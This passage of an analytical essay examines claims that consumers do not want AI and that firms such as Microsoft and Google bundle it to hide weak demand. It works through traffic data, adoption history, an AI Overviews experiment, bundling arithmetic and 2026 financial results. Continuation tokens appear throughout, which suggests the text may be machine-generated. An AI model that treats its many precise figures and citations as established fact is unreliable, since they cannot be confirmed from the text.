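Two years before the force-feeding essay, Gioia had already argued that demand for AI was weak. His August 2023 article was titled "Ugly Numbers from Microsoft and ChatGPT Reveal that AI Demand is Already Shrinking." He wrote that consumers were treating AI like the America Online disks that used to arrive in the mail, according to the summary quoted by Bjarnason (2023), in *Ugly Numbers from Microsoft and ChatGPT*. His evidence included falling traffic to ChatGPT's website. He argued that the number of visitors "should be doubling every few weeks" if AI really worked, and that the pattern looked more like a fad.

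The blogger Matt Birchler replied on Birchtree, in *Basing one’s whole argument on an irrelevant metric*. He wrote that a service that had grown from nothing to 100 million users in a few months could not keep doubling every few weeks, and that schools were out for the summer. He added that the ChatGPT website was only one way to use the technology. He no longer visited it but used ChatGPT every day through another program on his computer, and the traffic figures did not include that use.

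Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about 10% in both June and July 2023 and by 3.2% in August, to 1.43 billion, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT website traffic declines for third month* (2023). The number of unique visitors, however, rose slightly in August, to 180.5 million.

Similarweb also suspected that the school holidays had contributed to the fall in ChatGPT's traffic. It reported that more than a quarter of the site's audience was aged 18 to 24. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT traffic falls for the third month in a row, data shows* adds that American traffic rose by 0.4% in August, as students there began going back to class. The holidays do not explain the whole decline, because the average time people spent on the site had been falling since March.

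Gioia was wrong about what would happen next. ChatGPT now has more than six times as many weekly users as its website had visitors in all of August 2023. Birchler was right about the metric. He also expected AI's biggest successes to come from building it into software people already use. Gioia's next complaint was that companies had done this.

### Electricity, radio and the internet

By July 2025 Gioia was comparing AI with inventions that he said everybody wanted and paid for. Most of them spread more slowly than AI has. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1920 only about a third of American homes had electricity. About 40% of homes had a radio at the 1930 census, ten years after commercial broadcasting began. About half of American adults were online by 2000, roughly a decade after the web was invented. ChatGPT came out in November 2022,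 and by August 2025 half of Americans were using AI tools for work or study, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025).

ChatGPT's rapid growth does not prove that people want AI more than they wanted electric light. Electric companies had to wire each house and families had to buy radios, while ChatGPT is free and works on phones people already own. Facebook is a fairer comparison because it was also free. It needed about eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, though far fewer people had smartphones then.

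Gioia's claim that people paid for the older inventions is stronger, but his own list has exceptions. American families bought their radios and television sets, but for decades advertisers paid for most of the programs. Search engines and social media fit his pattern even less well, since billions of people use them and hardly anyone pays. If a pollster had asked people in 2005 whether they would pay extra for Google, fewer than 8% might well have said yes.

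Gioia could answer that his premise covers only innovations that helped society, and that social media did not. That answer does not work for search, which is useful by almost any standard. Low willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence that people do not want a product. But people chose to use Google and Facebook, so the comparison fits ChatGPT better than Copilot in Word.

### Disliking AI, using it and not paying

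Suppose a student would pay $15 a month for a chatbot if she could not get one free. The free version of ChatGPT does nearly everything she needs. The paid version is worth only another $4 a month to her, so she does not subscribe at $20. She would not pay extra for AI in Word either, because she can paste her essay into ChatGPT. She uses AI every day, but a pollster would count her among the 71% who would not pay extra for it.

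A student who uses AI may also think it is bad for the world, perhaps because she expects it to take the job she is training for. If she stopped using it, she would fall behind her classmates and the job would be no safer, so she keeps using it even though she might vote to restrict it. Many people similarly keep driving even though they dislike traffic.

This case gives Gioia a partial answer to Dash. People can each choose to use AI and still wish that nobody had it, so the public may not be glad AI exists, even with 1.2 billion voluntary users. However, the pressure on the student comes from her classmates, and an off switch in Word would not relieve it.

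### What people do without AI Overviews

Usage is even weaker evidence of what people want when a company decides where AI appears. For example, anyone who types a question into Google may see an AI Overview and become one of its users. A 2024 study by Gallup and Telescope, cited by Brookings, found that about 99% of Americans use a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realize that these products use AI.

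People's behavior on search pages with AI Overviews is hard to interpret. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages with one, and they were more likely to end their browsing session after those visits. Some had presumably found their answer, and others may have given up.

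In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), the economists Agarwal and Sen tested what people do when Google's AI summaries are removed. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. It removed every AI Overview for a second group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search, for every query.

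Google had prepared a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links, compared with 0.61 for people who did not see it. Many evidently read the summary instead of opening a website.

But the people who lost the summaries did not seem to miss them. They searched about as often as the first group and gave Google the same ratings for satisfaction, quality and ease of finding information, around 4 out of 5. More than 95% of each group either noticed no change or were unsure. The experiment did not find that the summaries increase searching or satisfaction, as Google claims they do.

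Two weeks is a short time, and a five-point scale could miss a small convenience, such as saving a few seconds on a recipe. The participants were also volunteers from a paid research panel, using Chrome on a computer. Within those limits, this is the best evidence on what people would lose if AI Overviews were opt-in, which for most seems to be very little.

The group sent to AI Mode gave ratings about a point lower, and many more of its members dropped out. Some installed other extensions that forced Google to show plain web links, even though the researchers were paying them to keep the study's extension for two weeks. Because so many left, Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory, and the true reaction was probably worse than the ratings of those who stayed indicate. AI Mode is a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people choose to visit, so the participants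 may have objected less to the chatbot itself than to getting it for every search, even when they only wanted a link.

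## Why companies bundle AI

Gioia thinks companies have spent far more on AI than willing customers will ever pay back, so they bundle it to spread the cost, hide the losses and produce large user counts to show investors.

In *Is the Bubble Bursting?*, an article from the summer of 2025, Gioia wrote that a few technology companies were betting everything on AI data centers without having created "any meaningful stand-alone businesses" from the technology. Meta and Google still made their money from advertising, and Microsoft was adding AI to successful products and "irritating customers in the process." He cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the data centers would cost almost $3 trillion over three years and that the companies had cash for only half of it. He argued that consumers would eventually have to pay, directly or through the price of other things, but he saw no sign that they would.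 In his view, companies therefore had to give AI away or attach it to something successful to get people to use it.

Spreading the cost of AI differs from hiding its losses, though Gioia treats them together. If the extra $30 a year from each Office subscriber covers what Microsoft spends on Copilot, there is no loss to hide. If it doesn't, outsiders cannot see how large the loss is.

### Competing with ChatGPT

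A company might also bundle AI to protect a product it already sells. Someone who drafts letters in ChatGPT and pastes them into a free editor no longer needs Word, so Microsoft has a reason to put an assistant in Word even if the assistant never makes money.

Microsoft's next change to Office fits this explanation. In October 2025 it announced a more expensive tier of Microsoft 365 that combined the Office programs with a chatbot and AI features such as image generation. It planned to move Copilot Pro subscribers to this tier eventually. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Folds AI Service Into Office in Bid to Take on ChatGPT* (2025), the company was betting that Office's wide use would help it compete with OpenAI.

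The January price rise made Office users pay for AI. The later combined subscription affected people who were already paying for AI by choice, so it is a poor example of force-feeding. But it supports Gioia's point about hidden demand. Microsoft could previously use Copilot Pro sales to count the consumers who would pay extra for its AI, and a combined subscription makes them harder to count.

Microsoft had reason to worry about ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Consumers Aren't Flocking to Microsoft's AI Tool 'Copilot'* relays a report that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, showed executives a chart of consumer Copilot users in early 2025, and the line had been almost flat for a year. ChatGPT was growing fast, so the chart is better evidence that people did not want Microsoft's version of AI than that they don't want AI at all, which is the conclusion Gioia could draw from it.

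### Letting people try it

People often can't tell what a feature is worth until they have used it, which gives companies an innocent reason to include it. Microsoft offers business subscribers a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge. The full Copilot starts at $30 a month per user and roughly doubles the cost of Office. According to The Information's *How Microsoft Escaped the AI Margin Squeeze*, Microsoft told investors that more customers were using its assistants, but many were not paying.

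In December 2025 Microsoft announced higher prices for its business subscriptions, starting in July 2026. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*, reported that officials attributed the increase to AI features such as Copilot Chat, along with security and management tools. The price of one common plan, E3, went from $36 to $39 a month per user. Copilot Chat had previously been free, but customers could not turn it down and keep the old price.

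### The arithmetic of bundling

Software companies bundled products long before AI, often to their customers' benefit. Suppose a writer would pay $60 a year for Word and $20 for Excel, and an accountant would pay $20 for Word and $60 for Excel. A company that charges $60 for each program sells one copy of each and earns $120. At $20 each, it sells four copies and earns $80. If it sells the two together for $80, both customers buy the bundle and the company earns $160. Neither customer pays more than the programs are worth to them.

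Adding AI to a subscription people already have can turn out worse. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers who pay $70 a year for its office programs. Eight would also pay $240 a year for AI, and the other 92 would pay nothing for it. If the company sells AI separately, it earns $7,000 a year from the office programs and $1,920 from the AI, for a total of $8,920.

Now the company puts AI in every plan and charges $100. If everyone stays, it earns $10,000. The eight enthusiasts save $210 each, and the other 92 pay $30 more for something they don't want. If ten subscribers leave, the company still earns $9,000, more than before. It earns less than before only if at least eleven leave.

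These figures leave out the cost of running the AI. Another copy of Excel costs almost nothing to supply, but every AI request uses electricity and time on expensive chips. With ten subscribers gone, the company is only $80 ahead. If 40 of the remaining subscribers try the AI and each costs the company $3 a year, the gain disappears. A company that bundles AI purely for the money would therefore prefer that subscribers pay for the feature and not use it. The pop-ups shown to Word users make more sense if Microsoft wanted them to form a habit, or wanted user numbers to report.

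A company could also charge the same price when its customers like AI. Suppose the 92 would each pay $35 for it, while the eight would still pay $240. Selling AI separately at $240 still brings in $8,920, and including it at $100 brings in $10,000. Nobody has a reason to leave, because everyone gets the AI for less than it is worth to them. The new price and the renewals would look the same as at the company whose customers stayed reluctantly, so an outsider could not tell from bundling alone whether users are unwilling.

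Gioia could reply that the second company has no need to bundle, because it could sell AI as a $30 optional extra and all 100 subscribers would buy it. In practice, many would never get around to buying it, especially if they had not tried it, so the company would probably earn more by including it.

A better test is how openly the company offers the plan without AI. If nearly everyone values AI at more than $30, advertising a $70 plan costs the company very little. If most people value it at nothing, every subscriber who hears about the cheaper plan may cost the company $30 a year. Microsoft left the Classic plan out of its emails to Australian subscribers, which suggests that it expected a good number of them to take it. (It may also have feared that people would pick the cheapest plan without thinking about AI at all.)

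Under an agreement with the European Commission, Microsoft already sells its Office business plans with or without Teams, its program for online meetings. Foley writes that the E3 plan cost $36 a month with Teams and $27.45 without it before the July increase. If Microsoft had to do the same with Copilot, customers would see what they were paying for AI, and everyone else would see how many customers thought it was worth the money.

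### What Microsoft and Google disclose

Microsoft disclosed capital spending of $45.2 billion for July through September 2026, mostly on data centers and the equipment in them, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Earlier in the year, Hood had said the company expected to spend $190 billion in 2026. An accounting change would lower that figure to about $175 billion, according to Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

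The Office price rises could not cover much of that. If all 84 million consumer subscribers paid another $30 a year, Microsoft would collect about $2.5 billion. Another $3 a month on each of its roughly 450 million business seats would bring in about $16 billion a year, though the true figure must be lower because some plans went up by less. Together these come to about a tenth of a year's capital spending. Microsoft expects to recover much of the rest from Azure, its business of renting out computing power, where Hood said demand still exceeded supply, according to the Chinese financial site 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

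Revenue from AI is harder to find. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the same quarter, puts $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue into a segment called "Agents and Infra," which covers Azure and both the business and home versions of Office. Microsoft now reports Azure's revenue, $33.2 billion, but Azure also hosts ordinary websites and databases. Revenue from home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 rose 17%, but the results do not separate the effect of higher prices from that of new subscribers, or show how many subscribers use Copilot.

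Outsiders can roughly estimate revenue from the full business version of Copilot. Huamani reports more than 30 million paid seats in July 2026, or about 7% of business seats, which is higher than the 4% that seemed likely from MediaPost's report. At $30 a month each, those seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3% of Microsoft's revenue, and less after any discounts. Gioia is right on the narrower point that nobody outside the company can say whether Copilot makes a profit, because the cost of running it remains unknown.

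Accounting rules probably conceal more of AI's cost than bundling does. A company subtracts the cost of a data center from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use it. Microsoft could therefore report operating income of $45.9 billion, up 21%, in a quarter when its capital spending was almost as large. It would spread the cost the same way if it sold Copilot only to people who asked for it.

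Google's accounts are less helpful because Google does not charge for AI Overviews. Any money these summaries bring in comes from advertisers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has long reported search advertising revenue as a single figure, so its accounts don't show whether searches with a summary earn more than those without.

If companies bundled AI to keep investors from noticing its cost, they have not succeeded. AI spending turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft was in better shape, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening divide among the biggest spenders.

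Gioia's claim about usage figures fits Google better than Microsoft. Microsoft's 30 million seats are licenses that employers chose to buy on top of Office. But Google told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users, and that count includes people who scrolled past the summary to reach the links.

### Krugman on courting investors

Krugman's charge that AI companies alarmed the public while trying to impress investors concerns their statements, not their bundling. His example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Investors may take this to mean enormous savings on wages, while office workers take it to mean they will lose their jobs.

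This argument assumes the forecasts were a sales pitch, but Krugman gives little evidence of what the executives privately believed, and some of them may have believed their forecasts. The argument doesn't require weak demand, since a company with eager customers could still exaggerate to raise money.

Krugman's second explanation for the backlash, after marketing, is that people feel companies are forcing AI on them, which is close to Gioia's view. He says consumers are being "force-fed" AI, and he thinks employers make their staff use it partly because financial markets reward companies for adopting it quickly, whatever the results. That would give employers a reason to buy AI licenses even if neither their staff nor their customers had asked for them.

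### AI as a business of its own

Gioia's claim that AI had produced no meaningful stand-alone business referred to the large companies building the data centers. It fairly described Meta and Google in 2025, but it does not fit OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI as their main product.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion that quarter, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts what customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves out its partners' share of some such purchases.

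Neither company made an operating profit that quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic lost a little over half a billion dollars. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, that loss included a $5 billion charge for computing hardware that Anthropic had to buy at a premium because demand was higher than it expected. The unexpected demand is some evidence against the claim that few people want its product.

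Gioia's doubts about who will pay for the data centers have held up better. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due within a year, and some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The company can meet these bills only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep lending it money and buying its shares.

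He was also right that AI companies earn a lot of their money from one another. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026). OpenAI's investors must have supplied part of that money.

But businesses can pay for AI even if consumers don't want it. A bank that uses AI to write software, for example, can pay for it out of what it saves on programmers. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, and hardly any of those can be individual consumers. It is less certain whether businesses are saving enough to cover the cost. Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* cites a study by the consulting firm Bain in which AI was paying off much less than companies had expected.

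### The bubble forecast

In the bubble essay, Gioia guessed that the boom would last "Maybe a few weeks or a few months or a few quarters." For more than a year, there were scares, but the boom continued. Technology shares dropped in December 2025 after a report that Microsoft had lowered its sales targets for some AI products, according to Axios' *Microsoft hiccup is the latest sign of AI anxiety*. Microsoft denied that it had cut its overall targets. In June 2026 the Nasdaq had its worst day in 14 months, but the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies weighted heavily toward technology, reached a record in early October.

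By November 25 the index had fallen 20% from its record, wiping out more than $8.5 trillion in market value. 凤凰网 attributes much of this to worries about AI spending, the cause Gioia had named. It also mentions the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive and midterm victories by candidates who opposed new data centers. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares slipped below their $83 offer price within days.

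AI shares recovered somewhat at the end of November, although Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008. AI shares fell again on December 4 on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

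Gioia can fairly say that trouble arrived within a few quarters, but his forecast was vague enough to fit a crash at almost any time in the following year or more. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, closed that day at 24,187, still more than 10% higher than at the end of August 2025. If the bubble has burst, investors have so far lost only part of what they gained after his warning. Even a much bigger crash would be weak evidence that people don't want AI. The number of people using the internet kept rising while the Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value after March 2000.
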